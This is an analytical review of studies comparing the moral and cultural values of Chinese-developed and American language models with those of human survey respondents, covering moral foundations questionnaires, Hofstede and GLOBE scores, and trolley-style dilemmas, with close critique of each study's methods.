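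No single question explains much of the gap. Even leaving out homosexuality removes only a tenth of it. The four largest reductions add up to 0.090, about a third of the gap. The effects don't add up exactly when several questions are left out together, but most of the gap would evidently remain on the other 15 questions. Haslett and colleagues' claim that the greater similarity to Americans can be traced to a few questions goes further than these numbers support.

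Homosexuality was the only question on which the developer's country mattered. Leaving it out narrowed the gap by about 0.037 for Chinese-developed models and 0.019 for American ones. The researchers conclude that, relative to their other answers, the Chinese-developed models rate homosexuality as slightly more justifiable than the American models do. On this topic, the Chinese-developed models are further from Chinese public opinion than the American models are.

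For the MFQ-2, the researchers left out all six statements of one foundation at a time. Only the result for care was consistent with that foundation explaining the American lean. Without the care statements, the gap fell from 0.175 to about 0.119. These statements are about compassion, such as "Caring for people who have suffered is an important virtue." Americans and the models rated them higher than those of any other foundation, while Chinese participants gave them only average ratings for the questionnaire. The Chinese-developed models favoured care as much as the American models did.

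Standardising turns every answer into a relative priority, so when the Chinese participants put loyalty high, something else had to rank lower. Their average rating for care therefore doesn't mean that they were indifferent to suffering. Atari and colleagues describe a similar pattern in an earlier comparison, made with the first version of the questionnaire. Eastern participants were more concerned than Western ones about loyalty and purity, but only very slightly more concerned about care. Those participants had found an academic website and answered in English, so they were hardly typical of their countries.

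The loyalty and authority statements reduced the models' lean toward Americans, although one might expect them to produce it, since people often contrast Western individualism with Chinese respect for the group and its leaders. Without the loyalty statements, the models' similarity to Americans rose by about 0.03 and their similarity to Chinese participants by about 0.01, so the gap grew. Without the authority statements, similarity rose by about 0.02 for Americans and fell slightly for Chinese participants. The models' loyalty and authority ratings therefore fit the Chinese participants better than the Americans, at least relative to the rest of the questionnaire.

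### Do Chinese participants simply agree less with one another?

Haslett and colleagues also compared each country's average answers with those of individual respondents. On the WVS, the Chinese average was closer to individual Chinese respondents than to individual Americans, but on the MFQ-2 it was slightly closer to individual Americans.

This odd result follows from the way the measure works. After standardisation, a model's average similarity to the members of a group is the product of two numbers:

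average similarity to individuals = agreement within the group × similarity to the group's average profile

Agreement here means the average similarity between the group's members and the group's average profile. If members rank the statements in much the same way, agreement is close to 1. If they rank them very differently, agreement is low, and no profile can be very similar to most members, whatever values it expresses.

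The average Chinese profile matches itself perfectly, so its score with Chinese individuals equals the agreement among them. Its score with Americans equals the agreement among Americans multiplied by the similarity between the two national averages, which can't exceed 1. Since its score with Americans was higher, the Americans must have agreed with one another on the MFQ-2 more than the Chinese participants did.

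A gap can therefore appear even when a model is equally similar to both countries' average answers. Suppose agreement is 0.40 among Americans and 0.25 among Chinese participants, and a model has a similarity of 0.7 to both national averages. It would score 0.7 × 0.40 = 0.28 with individual Americans and 0.7 × 0.25 = 0.175 with individual Chinese participants, so by the study's measure it would lean toward Americans by about 0.1.

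The paper's reply is that the models lean much further than the average Chinese profile, with a substantially larger gap between nationalities for each of the 20 models. This shows that the models do not answer like the average Chinese participant, but it does not show that they favour American priorities. In the example above, if the two national averages have a similarity of 0.65, the average Chinese profile would score 0.26 with Americans and 0.25 with Chinese participants. The neutral model's gap is ten times as large as this gap of 0.01. The average Chinese profile is a poor benchmark for neutrality because it is, by definition, as close to the Chinese average as any profile can be.

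A fairer test would compare each model directly with each country's average profile, or divide each similarity by the agreement within the group. The published comparison makes neither correction, but the rough similarity levels above allow an estimate of how much correcting might matter.

Lower agreement among the Chinese participants could explain the whole gap on the MFQ-2 only if their agreement were about 40 percent of the American level. Given the odd result for the average Chinese profile, the two national averages would then have a similarity of a little over 0.4, which is low but not absurd for two groups that differ over both care and loyalty. The size of the American lean on the MFQ-2 is therefore uncertain. The difference over care remains, because it concerns the average answers themselves. Models and Americans put care first, and the Chinese participants did not. But care accounts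 for only about a third of the gap, and no other foundation helps to explain the rest. If lower agreement among the Chinese participants were partly responsible, one would expect the gap to be spread thinly over the whole questionnaire in this way.

On the WVS, the same explanation is much less plausible. For it to hold, agreement among the Chinese respondents would have to be about half the American level. Since the average Chinese profile was closer to Chinese individuals, the similarity between the two national averages would then have to be below about 0.5. That would be surprising, because both countries presumably condemn items on the list such as terrorism and bribery. The WVS result is therefore the better evidence that the models' moral priorities are closer to American ones.

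It is unclear why the Chinese participants agreed less with one another on the MFQ-2. Haslett and colleagues take it as a reminder that values vary within a society. Some members of the paid online panel may also have answered carelessly, although Atari and colleagues removed anyone who failed an attention check. Participants may also have interpreted the Mandarin statements differently. If Chinese people do disagree more about moral priorities, any single model will represent them less well than it represents Americans, but if the variation comes from carelessness or translation, the gap is partly a measurement error.

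### Other moral foundations tests

Several other studies have used moral foundations tests on Chinese-developed models, but none includes a Chinese human sample. They can show how these models compare with American ones, but not whether the models' answers are closer to those of Chinese or American people.

Costa, Alves and Vicente (2025), in *Moral Susceptibility and Robustness under Persona Role-Play in Large Language Models*, used the older 30-item questionnaire, which covers five foundations and uses a scale from 0 to 5. They asked 15 models each question ten times. The table shows the two DeepSeek models' scores without a persona, next to those of two similar American models.

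| Model | Care | Fairness | Loyalty | Authority | Purity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3 | 4.57 | 4.72 | 2.95 | 3.20 | 2.55 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 4.50 | 4.82 | 2.92 | 2.48 | 1.35 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 4.12 | 4.83 | 3.37 | 2.93 | 2.28 |
| GPT-4.1 Mini | 4.50 | 4.72 | 2.57 | 2.32 | 1.37 |
| Average of 15 models | 4.11 | 4.41 | 2.53 | 2.55 | 1.95 |

Both DeepSeek models rated care and fairness far above the other three foundations, as most of the American models did. The exceptions were Claude Sonnet 4.5, which rated purity above care, and GPT-4.1 Nano, which rated loyalty almost as high as care. High authority scores do not seem to be specific to the Chinese models. DeepSeek V3 had the highest of the 15, but GPT-4o Mini was only 0.02 lower and DeepSeek V3.1 was below the average. Across all five scores, V3 was closer to Meta's Llama 4 Scout than to its successor, V3.1, which was almost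 identical to OpenAI's GPT-4.1 Mini.

Small differences in this table deserve little weight. The authority scores of the two DeepSeek models have standard errors of 0.37 and 0.61, so even the drop from 3.20 to 2.48 could be chance. Costa and colleagues had 15 models play a range of characters, and DeepSeek V3 was the least consistent. Its repeated answers to the same question in the same role had an average standard deviation of about 0.31 points, compared with about 0.01 for Claude Sonnet 4.5.

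On loyalty, both DeepSeek models were somewhat above the average, and another kind of test produced similar results. Kirgis (2025), in *Differences in the Moral Foundations of Large Language Models*, had 21 models rate 116 short scenes of wrongdoing from 0 (not at all wrong) to 4 (extremely wrong). In one scene, an employee jokes with competitors about how badly the company did last year. On average, the models judged violations of care, fairness and liberty more harshly than a sample of American adults did, and violations of loyalty, authority and sanctity more leniently. The largest difference was on loyalty.

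In this test, DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1 were closer to the American sample than the newest models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were. The newer American models moved away from the human sample mainly by giving less weight to loyalty and authority. A model that gives loyalty more weight is closer to the average American, but it may also be closer to Chinese people, since the Chinese MFQ-2 participants rated loyalty highly too. The test would need a Chinese sample to show which group the model resembles more. The result is consistent with the low MFQ-2 similarities that Haslett and colleagues found even with Americans, since a model can be closer to Americans than to Chinese people and still be some way from both.

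Researchers giving Qwen models the MFQ-2 have mostly had them answer as people from particular countries. In *Cultural Bias in Large Language Models*, Münker (2025) used each of six models, including Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen2.5-72B, to simulate 50 respondents per country, and compared their answers with those of the 19 populations in the main MFQ-2 data. These populations include neither China nor the United States, and Japan is the only East Asian country. Qwen2.5-7B came closest to the human answers overall, ahead of Qwen2.5-72B and the Llama and Mistral models. But both Qwen models matched Japan worst, so their Chinese origin gave them no visible advantage in imitating a neighbouring society.

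The distances are hard to interpret. Münker describes them as mean absolute differences on a scale from 1 to 5, where no difference can exceed 4, but the table includes values up to 4.79. The figures therefore can't be ordinary differences in rating points, though the order of the models and countries may still be right.

*Culturally Grounded Personas in Large Language Models* tested Qwen3.5-9B, Llama 3.1 8B and gpt-oss-20B on the MFQ-2, with each model answering as people from different cultures. In all three models, ratings of loyalty, authority and purity changed clearly with the culture, while ratings of the foundations that protect individuals, such as care, changed much less. In Haslett's data, care is the one foundation that helps to explain why models resemble Americans more than Chinese participants. A model that changes its loyalty and authority ratings when answering as a Chinese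 person, but still rates care highest, therefore keeps the priority that most clearly separates it from the Chinese sample.

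## Which studies find a distinct Chinese value profile, and which do not?

Studies that use other frameworks disagree about whether Chinese-developed models have a distinct value profile. Five report that these models are more collectivist than American ones, place more weight on harmony, or place less weight on personal success. Four others report that models from the two countries have much in common. Differences in method could explain much of this disagreement without any cultural difference. In the two studies that allow a fairly direct comparison with published scores for both countries, the Chinese-developed models are closer to the American scores than to the Chinese ones, as Haslett and colleagues found on moral questions.

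### Hofstede, GLOBE and Schwartz

The Dutch social psychologist Geert Hofstede scored national cultures on six dimensions: power distance (how far people accept unequal power), individualism, uncertainty avoidance, motivation towards achievement (formerly "masculinity"), long-term orientation and indulgence. GLOBE, a leadership study of 17,370 people in 62 societies, extended his scheme to nine dimensions, including two kinds of collectivism, gender egalitarianism and assertiveness. Shalom Schwartz's theory instead sorts individuals' motives into ten values, such as power, achievement, benevolence and tradition.

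Hofstede's questionnaire has 24 questions, four for each dimension. *Cultural Value Differences of LLMs* (2024) notes that critics find it too simple and psychometrically weak, although much cross-cultural research relies on it. Each dimension's score is λ₁(Q₁ − Q₂) + λ₂(Q₃ − Q₄) + C, where the Qs are the four answers and λ₁, λ₂ and C are constants. Because the formula subtracts one answer from another, a model that rates everything a point higher gets the same score.

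### What the studies report

Two studies from 2024 found differences between Chinese and American models, but they are now mainly of historical interest because developers have since replaced the models tested. Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Moral Beliefs across LLMs through a Pluralistic Framework*, gave four models 472 moral choices, such as whether a divorced mother should enter a sham marriage to get free treatment for her sick child. The researchers linked each option to moral principles and ranked the principles by how strongly each model favoured them. They called the Chinese models, ChatGLM and Ernie, collectivist and the American models, GPT-3.5 and Gemini, individualist. Ernie, for example, favoured public safety and social order, while the American models favoured respect for individual wishes. Karinshak, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *LLM-GLOBE*, found significant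 differences between Chinese-developed and American models on seven of the nine GLOBE dimensions.

In *Cultural Value Alignment in Large Language Models*, Segerer (2025) had each model rate how much it resembled the people in 40 short portraits, such as someone who wants to be in charge and tell others what to do. DeepSeek R1 gave lower ratings to portraits of power and achievement than GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 did. In *Cultural Representation Bias and Alignment Divergence in Large Language Models*, Kan, He and colleagues (2026) report that Chinese models favour "Harmony" where Western models favour "Autonomy", a contrast between models rather than between models and people. In *Understanding Cultural Alignment in Multilingual LLMs via Natural Debate Statements*, Negru, Lemnaru and colleagues (2026) asked four models whether they agreed with 281 statements from the debate site Kialo, and concluded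 that models reflect the values of the country that developed them.

In *Divergence or Fusion?*, a poster for an AAAI 2026 workshop, Ma, Tong and colleagues had 11 Chinese-developed and 9 American models rank 25 values, which fall into five groups. They found no significant difference between the two countries' models on any group. The models ranked values related to safety and accuracy highest and personal values such as emotional expression lowest.

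*Cross-Cultural Value Alignment Frameworks for Responsible AI Governance* (Liu, Gu and colleagues, 2025) audited more than 20 models, mostly by pooling earlier experiments. Both Chinese and American models, including Qwen2-72B, GPT-4o and Llama-3-70B, preferred truth to loyalty and the community to the individual. Across all models in the experiment behind this finding, they chose truth in 93 percent of the truth-loyalty dilemmas and the community in 72 percent of the community-individual ones. If American models also side with the community, a collectivist answer from a Chinese-developed model is weak evidence of Chinese values.

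The largest test, *Do LLMs Have Values?* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, September 2026), sent 150,000 queries to each of 106 models and compared their answers with those of about 95,000 World Values Survey respondents on the ten Schwartz values. The leading models clustered together despite their different origins and did not resemble the people of any country. *An Evaluation of Cultural Value Alignment in LLM* (Sukiennik, Xu and colleagues, 2025) had ten models answer Hofstede's questionnaire as an average person from each of 20 countries. The Chinese and American models both imitated Americans better than they imitated Chinese people.

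The table gives the set-ups of five of these studies.

| Study | Chinese-developed models | American models | Instrument | Prompt language | Human benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liu, Zhu and colleagues | ChatGLM2-6B, Ernie-Bot-turbo | GPT-3.5 Turbo, Gemini Pro | 472 moral choices | Chinese for all | 30 Chinese students |
| Karinshak and colleagues | GLM-4, Ernie 3.5 and 4.0, Qwen-14B | GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Claude, Gemini | GLOBE, as ratings and free text | Each model's own | Country scores from 2004 |
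| Sukiennik and colleagues | DeepSeek-V2.5, GLM-4 (9B), Qwen2.5 (7B, 32B, 72B) | GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4, GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5, Llama 3 70B | Hofstede ratings, with a persona | 20 languages for all | Published country scores |
| Segerer | DeepSeek R1 | GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 | 40 Schwartz portraits | English | None |
| Negru and colleagues | DeepSeek-R1-0528, Qwen2.5-72B | GPT-4.1, Llama 3 70B | Debate statements scored on Hofstede | Both, but each model's own for the main result | Published country scores |

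### Different from American models, but not closer to China

Karinshak and colleagues asked each model 900 open questions, such as whether bonuses should depend on merit. A panel of language models then scored the answers from 1 to 7. The next table compares the average scores with those GLOBE published for people in the two countries.

| Dimension | Chinese-developed models | American models | People in China | People in the US |
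|---|---|---|---|---|
| Performance orientation | 4.37 | 4.53 | 5.67 | 6.14 |
| Power distance | 2.53 | 2.45 | 3.10 | 2.85 |
| Institutional collectivism | 4.84 | 4.59 | 4.56 | 4.17 |
| In-group collectivism | 5.10 | 4.51 | 5.09 | 5.77 |
| Gender egalitarianism | 6.23 | 6.83 | 3.68 | 5.06 |
| Uncertainty avoidance | 4.48 | 4.47 | 5.28 | 4.00 |
| Assertiveness | 3.94 | 4.29 | 5.44 | 4.32 |
| Future orientation | 5.54 | 6.20 | 4.73 | 5.31 |
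| Humane orientation | 5.27 | 6.29 | 5.32 | 5.53 |

The two groups of models differ significantly on seven dimensions, all except power distance and uncertainty avoidance. On five of the seven, they differ in the same direction as the two countries' people. On in-group collectivism and assertiveness, they differ in the opposite direction. The Chinese-developed models expressed more loyalty to family and organisation than the American ones did, which fits the stereotype of China, but in the human survey Americans scored higher than Chinese respondents.

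Averaging the absolute differences over the table's nine rows gives a rough measure of distance. The Chinese-developed models are 0.87 points from people in China and 0.66 from Americans, while the American models are 1.10 from people in China and 0.84 from Americans. So the Chinese-developed models are closer to people in China than the American models are, but closer still to Americans. Much of the gap between their two distances comes from gender egalitarianism, where they score 2.55 points above people in China. Without that row, the distances are nearly equal, at 0.67 and 0.60. The human scores are more than twenty years old, and attitudes to gender may have changed since.

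In the 2024 comparison with Chinese students, GPT-3.5 and Gemini made the choices closest to the students' own, even though Liu, Zhu and colleagues called both models individualist. ChatGLM came closest only when the researchers compared rankings of principles. The rankings excluded choices made with the lowest confidence, which removed 43 percent of ChatGLM's choices and none of the other models'. When asked the same questions three times, ChatGLM chose the same option every time in only 56 percent of cases, compared with at least 89 percent for the other models.

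The students' ten favourite principles included honesty, care and respect for personal dignity, but not public order, so a collectivist model would not necessarily resemble them. Thirty university students are also far too few to represent China, as Liu, Zhu and colleagues acknowledge.

Sukiennik and colleagues measured imitation with what they call the deviation ratio:

deviation ratio = distance of the country's scores from the 20-country average ÷ distance of the model's answers from the country's scores

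A model that always gave the 20-country average, whichever country it had to imitate, would get a ratio of 1. Across all ten models, the ratio was 1.99 for the United States, so their errors were about half as large as if they had always given the average. For China it was 0.87, so they did slightly worse than the average would have. The Chinese-developed models imitated Americans better than the American models did, in both English and Chinese.

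The ratio rises with a country's distance from the average, so a country with unusual scores can get a high ratio despite sizeable errors. Because every prompt assigned a nationality, the test measures how well the models imitate people of that nationality, not the values they express by default.

Negru and colleagues report the closest match between Chinese-developed models and China, but their main comparison exaggerates it. They kept only the statements on which the two groups of models gave different answers, which guarantees that the groups look different. When they used all the relevant statements, Qwen2.5-72B still followed China's published profile, but DeepSeek-R1 did not. DeepSeek-R1 scored low on power distance and achievement, where China scores high, and had the highest indulgence score of the four models, where China scores low.

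The labels are another weak point because the models under test helped produce them. GPT, Llama, DeepSeek and Qwen models labelled which dimension each statement measures and in which direction. Four people checked a sample and mostly agreed with the labels, but they came from the United States and Europe.

### Ratings and free text

The same model can appear to hold opposite values depending on the answer format. Karinshak and colleagues asked the models open questions and also had them rate GLOBE's 75 survey items from 1 to 7 while playing 489 workplace roles. The Chinese-developed models appeared to accept hierarchy in the ratings, averaging 4.70 on power distance, but to reject it in free text, where they averaged 2.53.

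In the ratings, the Chinese-developed models scored higher than the American ones on all nine dimensions, including both power distance and gender egalitarianism. GLM-4 averaged above 5 on every dimension. The researchers suspect that some models tend to give high numbers regardless of the question. They trust the free-text responses more, and GLM-4 did not stand out in those.

The direction of the scale may have added to the problem. In the study's example item, 1 means "strongly agree" and 7 means "strongly disagree", and the researchers write that the ratings needed no further scoring. If they did not reverse such items, a low average would mean strong support. That could explain why the American models averaged only 2.35 on performance orientation, while Americans scored 6.14.

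DeepSeek's low ratings for power and achievement also have a non-cultural explanation. Segerer found that it often answered that, as an AI, it had no personal goals or ambitions. Gemini gave a similar disclaimer about wanting to impress others, but then chose "a little like me". The two models may therefore differ in how they interpret a question about themselves, not in how much they value success.

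The size of the effect is also very uncertain. Segerer's estimate implies that DeepSeek's odds of giving these portraits a higher rating were about an eighth of the odds its other ratings would suggest, but the 95 percent interval runs from about 0.5 percent to 91 percent of those odds. Segerer had predicted that a model from a collectivist culture would put more weight on benevolence and universalism, but DeepSeek did not.

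Zhang and colleagues placed models in concrete situations before asking about the Schwartz values, which leaves less room for answering as an AI. Achievement was one of the three strongest values of the model they list as DeepSeek Chat. Segerer tested a different version, so the contrast can't be attributed to the format alone, but the result is evidence against DeepSeek models being modest in general.

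In the same data, Kimi K2, GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4.1 mini had the same three leading values, which were stimulation, self-direction and hedonism. DeepSeek Chat was 0.92 from the average human profile, and Kimi K2 and GPT-4o were both 0.95 from it, while the average distance between humans was 0.53. ByteDance's Doubao 1.5 was much closer to the human profile, at 0.54, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro was the furthest away, at 1.51.

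### When each model answers in its own language

If Chinese-developed models answer in Chinese and American models answer in English, a difference between them could come from the developer or the language. Negru and colleagues' data can separate the two because all four models answered in both languages. The clearest case is long-term orientation, scored from −2 to 2, where agreeing that governments should push for 100 percent renewable energy counts as a long-term answer.

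| Model | English | Chinese |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 0.18 | 0.64 |
| Llama 3 70B | 1.09 | 1.18 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 1.09 | 1.00 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 0.18 | 0.73 |

The Chinese-developed pair scores higher than the American pair on preference for the long term only when each model answers in its own language. The averages are then (1.00 + 0.73)/2 = 0.865 for the Chinese-developed pair and (0.18 + 1.09)/2 = 0.635 for the American pair. When all four models answer in English, both pairs average 0.635. When all four answer in Chinese, the American pair is slightly ahead, at 0.91 to 0.865.

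GPT-4.1 and Qwen2.5-72B both give more long-term answers in Chinese than in English. The own-language comparison sets Qwen's higher Chinese score against GPT's lower English one, which makes an effect of language look like a difference between countries. The individual scores are imprecise because only 24 statements measure this dimension, but they still illustrate how the design can mislead.

The same calculation for all six dimensions gives more mixed results. Each figure is the Chinese-developed pair's average minus the American pair's average.

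| Dimension | Each in its own language | All in English | All in Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power distance | 0.08 | 0.17 | 0.05 |
| Individualism | −0.12 | −0.14 | −0.06 |
| Achievement | 0.18 | 0.13 | 0.17 |
| Uncertainty avoidance | 0.01 | −0.13 | 0.06 |
| Long-term orientation | 0.23 | 0.00 | −0.05 |
| Indulgence | −0.14 | −0.16 | −0.41 |

On power distance, individualism, achievement and indulgence, the gap has the same direction in every column, so language alone can't explain it. On indulgence, the gap is less than half as large when each model answers in its own country's language as when all four answer in Chinese. But with only two models per country, one model can produce the whole result. On indulgence in Chinese, the two Chinese-developed models, Qwen and DeepSeek, score −0.70 and 0.11, a difference about twice as large as the gap between the two countries' averages.

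*Do Large Language Models Encode Institutional Experience?* (2026) compared a DeepSeek model with Claude, GPT-4o, Gemini and Grok on dilemmas involving institutions, and found a difference in both Mandarin and English. In Mandarin, DeepSeek rated the acceptability of the behaviour in these dilemmas at 2.36 on average, and the Western models rated it at 2.84. In English the averages were 2.71 and 2.94. The gap is 0.48 in Mandarin and 0.23 in English, but comparing DeepSeek's Mandarin answers with the Western models' English ones would give a larger gap of 0.58.

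On interpersonal dilemmas in Mandarin, DeepSeek was more lenient than the Western models, scoring 2.12 to their 1.79, but this difference mostly disappeared in a second experiment with other dilemmas and model versions. The researchers think content moderation in the model's Mandarin training explains the pattern better than a general Chinese outlook on institutions.

In *LLM-GLOBE*, language also affects the scoring. Karinshak and colleagues weighted the panel's scores by 0.619 for GPT-4, 0.433 for Claude 3 Opus, −0.016 for Ernie 4.0 and 0.014 for Qwen-72B, so the combined score depended almost entirely on the two American judges. They then subtracted 0.372 from the score of every answer in Chinese. They fitted the weights and the deduction to human ratings of 144 answers, so the deduction may correct a real tendency by the panel to overrate Chinese text. But only the Chinese-developed models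 answered in Chinese, so any error in the deduction shifts only their scores.

If the 0.372 correction is added back, the gap in assertiveness almost disappears, the Chinese-developed models score higher than the American ones on performance orientation, and a gap of 0.45 appears on power distance, where the study found none. The Chinese-developed models are still closer to Americans than to Chinese people, with average distances of 0.66 and 0.90 respectively.

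### Model age and the choice of values

The age of the models doesn't fully explain the disagreement. Both differences and similarities appear in studies from 2024 and from 2026. Recent studies also don't always use recent models. Negru and colleagues, for example, used Qwen2.5-72B, from a generation that Alibaba released in September 2024. Zhang and colleagues found that successive releases from one developer can have different value profiles, as DeepSeek R1 and V4 Flash do on the Inglehart–Welzel map.

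The choice of values also affects the result. Ma and colleagues designed their list for AI, with entries such as helpfulness, accuracy, logic and harm prevention. Companies in both countries want accurate, safe products, so such a list leaves little room for cultural differences to appear. A model could rank accuracy first and still give distinctly Chinese or American answers about family, religion or authority. With only 20 models, the test could also miss a moderate difference between the countries, and the study included no people for comparison.

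The audit by Liu, Gu and colleagues shows that a model's country of origin can be a poor guide to its values. When models simulated American and Chinese survey respondents, the Chinese-developed ChatGLM2-6B fell between the two countries, while Llama-3-Chinese-8B-Instruct, an American model with additional Chinese training, leaned strongly towards China.

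## What do Chinese-developed models choose in trolley-style dilemmas?

In the available tests, Qwen and DeepSeek models usually favour the larger group, and how they treat age depends heavily on the model version and the scenario. These results do not show the pattern found in the Moral Machine experiment, where people in China were less inclined than Americans to spare the larger group or the younger one. The evidence is indirect, because most of the studies compare models with people worldwide rather than with the Chinese participants.

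### How the Chinese and American participants differ

The Moral Machine's website gives each country a score from 0 to 1 for the strength of each preference. Ng and Kasneci (2026), in *Auditing LLM-Governed Social Robots with Culture-Specific Moral Gradients*, list the scores of four countries for three of the preferences:

| Preference | China | United States | Japan | Mexico |
|---|---|---|---|---|
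| Sparing more people | 0.21 | 0.68 | 0.00 | 0.53 |
| Sparing the young | 0.10 | 0.63 | 0.28 | 0.68 |
| Sparing people of higher status | 0.43 | 0.52 | 0.37 | 0.63 |

These scores only compare countries with one another. Of the 117 countries on the website, the one with the weakest preference gets 0, the one with the strongest gets 1, and the rest fall in between. China's 0.10 for age doesn't mean that its participants spared the young in 10 percent of cases, or that they preferred to save the old.

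The scores are based on the average marginal component effect (AMCE). For the number of lives, this is the share of cases in which people spare the larger group minus the share in which they spare the smaller one. Japan's score of 0.00 corresponds to an AMCE of 0.374, so even there participants spared the larger group about 69 percent of the time. An AMCE can't exceed 1, so China's is at most 0.374 + 0.21 × (1 − 0.374) = 0.505, or about 75 percent. Chinese participants therefore spared the larger group at least twice as often as the smaller one. In all 130 countries with enough data, participants on balance favoured the many, the young and people of higher status.

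In 2020, Awad and colleagues studied how 70,000 people in 42 countries judged trolley dilemmas, including the classic switch case and the footbridge case, where someone has to push a person into the trolley's path. People in every country found the sacrifice more acceptable in the switch case, but the share who accepted it varied. People were more likely to reject sacrifices in countries with low relational mobility, where it is harder to replace friends and associates. This link was especially clear in Eastern countries.

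A model that answered like the Chinese participants would therefore still favour sparing larger groups and younger people, but less consistently than one that answered like the Americans.

### From many choices to one distance

A model that spares a girl over an elderly man in one dilemma may be favouring the young, favouring females or just picking the first option, so researchers use many scenarios. Jin and colleagues keep the other traits equal, for example by setting two girls against two elderly women. Other teams vary all the traits at random, so that the effects of the other traits average out. If a model spares the young in 80 of 100 choices between young and old, its preference is 0.80 as a proportion, or 0.80 − 0.20 = 0.60 as an average marginal component effect (AMCE).

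Jin and colleagues then combine six proportions, one for each preference, into a single distance between the model and a human population. They subtract the human proportion from the model's for each preference, square the differences, add them up and take the square root. The distance ranges from 0, a perfect match, to √6 (about 2.45). In the following hypothetical example, population A has a weaker preference than population B for sparing larger groups and younger people, and the two agree on the other four preferences.

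| Preference | Model | Population A | Population B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humans over pets | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| More lives over fewer | 0.90 | 0.70 | 0.80 |
| Young over old | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.75 |
| Women over men | 0.85 | 0.55 | 0.55 |
| Fit over less fit | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Higher over lower status | 0.75 | 0.65 | 0.65 |

The differences from population A are 0.20, 0.20, 0.20, 0.30, 0.10 and 0.10. Their squares add up to 0.23, which gives a distance of 0.48. The same calculation for population B gives 0.40, so the model is closer to B. But more than half of each distance comes from the model's strong preferences for women and for humans over pets, on which the two populations don't differ.

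The distance also doesn't show whether a model's preference is stronger or weaker than a population's. A model that spared the larger group 50 percent of the time would be as far from population A on that preference as this one, which spares it 90 percent of the time. Readers need the separate proportions to tell whether a model has the weaker Chinese preferences, but most studies report only the distance for the Chinese-developed models.

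### Qwen 2 in 107 languages

Jin and colleagues released their test, MultiTP, in 2024 and published it in 2025. They ran it on 19 models, two of which, Qwen 2 7B and Qwen 2 72B, are Chinese-developed. Each model's overall distance is an average over the 107 languages, weighted by number of speakers. The table shows six of the 19 models. The last column shows how much a model's preferences vary between languages. This measure ranged from 14.7 to 24.7.

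| Model | Distance from people | Rank (1 = closest) | Variation between languages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.55 | 1 | 18.0 |
| Qwen 2 7B | 0.77 | 6 | 22.2 |
| GPT-4 | 0.81 | 8 | 15.8 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 1.17 | 17 | 21.7 |
| Qwen 2 72B | 1.20 | 18 | 21.1 |
| GPT-4o Mini | 1.45 | 19 | 18.1 |

The smaller Qwen model's choices were slightly closer to people's than GPT-4's were, while the larger one's were further from people's than those of every other model except GPT-4o Mini. The order of the options can't explain this, because both Qwen models made the same choice in at least 97 percent of cases when the researchers swapped the options.

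A finding by Jin and colleagues suggests how Qwen 2 72B may differ from people. They report that models whose answers are far from people's often have extreme preferences, such as stronger ones for saving women, the young and people of higher status. They base this on the three models furthest from people, including Qwen 2 72B. If the description fits Qwen, it prefers saving the young more strongly than people worldwide do, so its preference is further from the Chinese participants' than from the Americans'. But it describes a group of models, and Qwen's own preferences could differ.

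Refusals may also contribute to the distances between models' answers and people's. Newer models tend to answer clearly when choosing between humans and pets or between more and fewer lives, but to avoid topics such as gender. Jin and colleagues modified four models, including Qwen 2 7B, to refuse less, and found that the modified versions gave answers closer to people's. A large distance can therefore result partly from a developer training a model not to answer certain questions.

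Both Qwen models varied more between languages than GPT-4 did, but the paper gives a Chinese-language distance only for Llama 3.1 70B, an American model. Llama's answers were closer to the human benchmark in Chinese (a distance of 0.38) than in Hindi (0.51), Arabic (0.54), English (0.58) or Spanish (0.68). That benchmark seems to be people worldwide, so the result doesn't show that Llama answers like a Chinese person when prompted in Chinese.

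Jin and colleagues also grouped languages in which a model had similar preferences. English and Chinese fell into the same group for Llama 3.1 70B but into different groups for GPT-3 and GPT-4. How much switching to Chinese matters therefore depends on the model, so the results for Llama can't substitute for results for Qwen.

### DeepSeek and later Qwen models in the Moral Machine

*Large-scale moral machine experiment on large language models* (bin Ahmad and Takemoto, 2024) covers 52 models, but those it discusses come from Western developers such as OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and Mistral, so it offers no direct evidence about Chinese-developed models. It does show how much Western models vary, which matters for interpreting any difference between Chinese and Western models.

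*Scaling Laws for Moral Machine Judgment in Large Language Models* (Takemoto, 2026), a follow-up, covers 75 model configurations, including the Qwen family and DeepSeek V3, V3.1 and V3.2. Most answered 10,000 scenarios, and those with extended reasoning answered 5,000. The distance is based on nine preferences instead of six. The three added preferences are between pedestrians crossing legally and those crossing illegally, between passengers and pedestrians, and between swerving and staying on course.

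Larger models made choices closer to people's. Takemoto estimates that the distance D falls with the number of parameters S as D ∝ S^−0.10, so a model ten times as large is about 21 percent closer. Model family (DeepSeek, Qwen, Llama or Gemma) made only a modest difference after accounting for size, release date and reasoning.

If that rule held in MultiTP, Qwen 2 72B's answers should have been about a fifth closer to people's than Qwen 2 7B's. Instead, they were more than 50% farther away. Both results may be right, since the two studies use different scenarios, preferences and languages, but a larger Qwen model can't be assumed to give more human answers. The rule also accounts for only half of the variation between models.

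DeepSeek and Llama may make different moral choices even though model family has little effect on how far a model is from people. Two models can be equally far from people because one always saves the young and the other ignores age. The benchmark is again the worldwide average, so the comparison can't show whether DeepSeek is closer to the Chinese participants.

### Pulling the lever

*Pull or Not to Pull?* (Ding, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) tested DeepSeek R1, DeepSeek V3, and Qwen 3 with and without reasoning, alongside models from four American companies. It used 27 dilemmas from Absurd Trolley Problems, a browser game that records its players' votes. The models had to answer yes or no in English and explain their choice.

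All the models, both Chinese-developed and American, pulled the lever in the original dilemma to save five people by killing one, as did 73 percent of players. They also pulled it to save five people by killing four. All of them chose to sacrifice themselves for five others, which only 38 percent of players did. In these dilemmas, the Chinese-developed models were no more reluctant than the American ones to sacrifice the few for the many.

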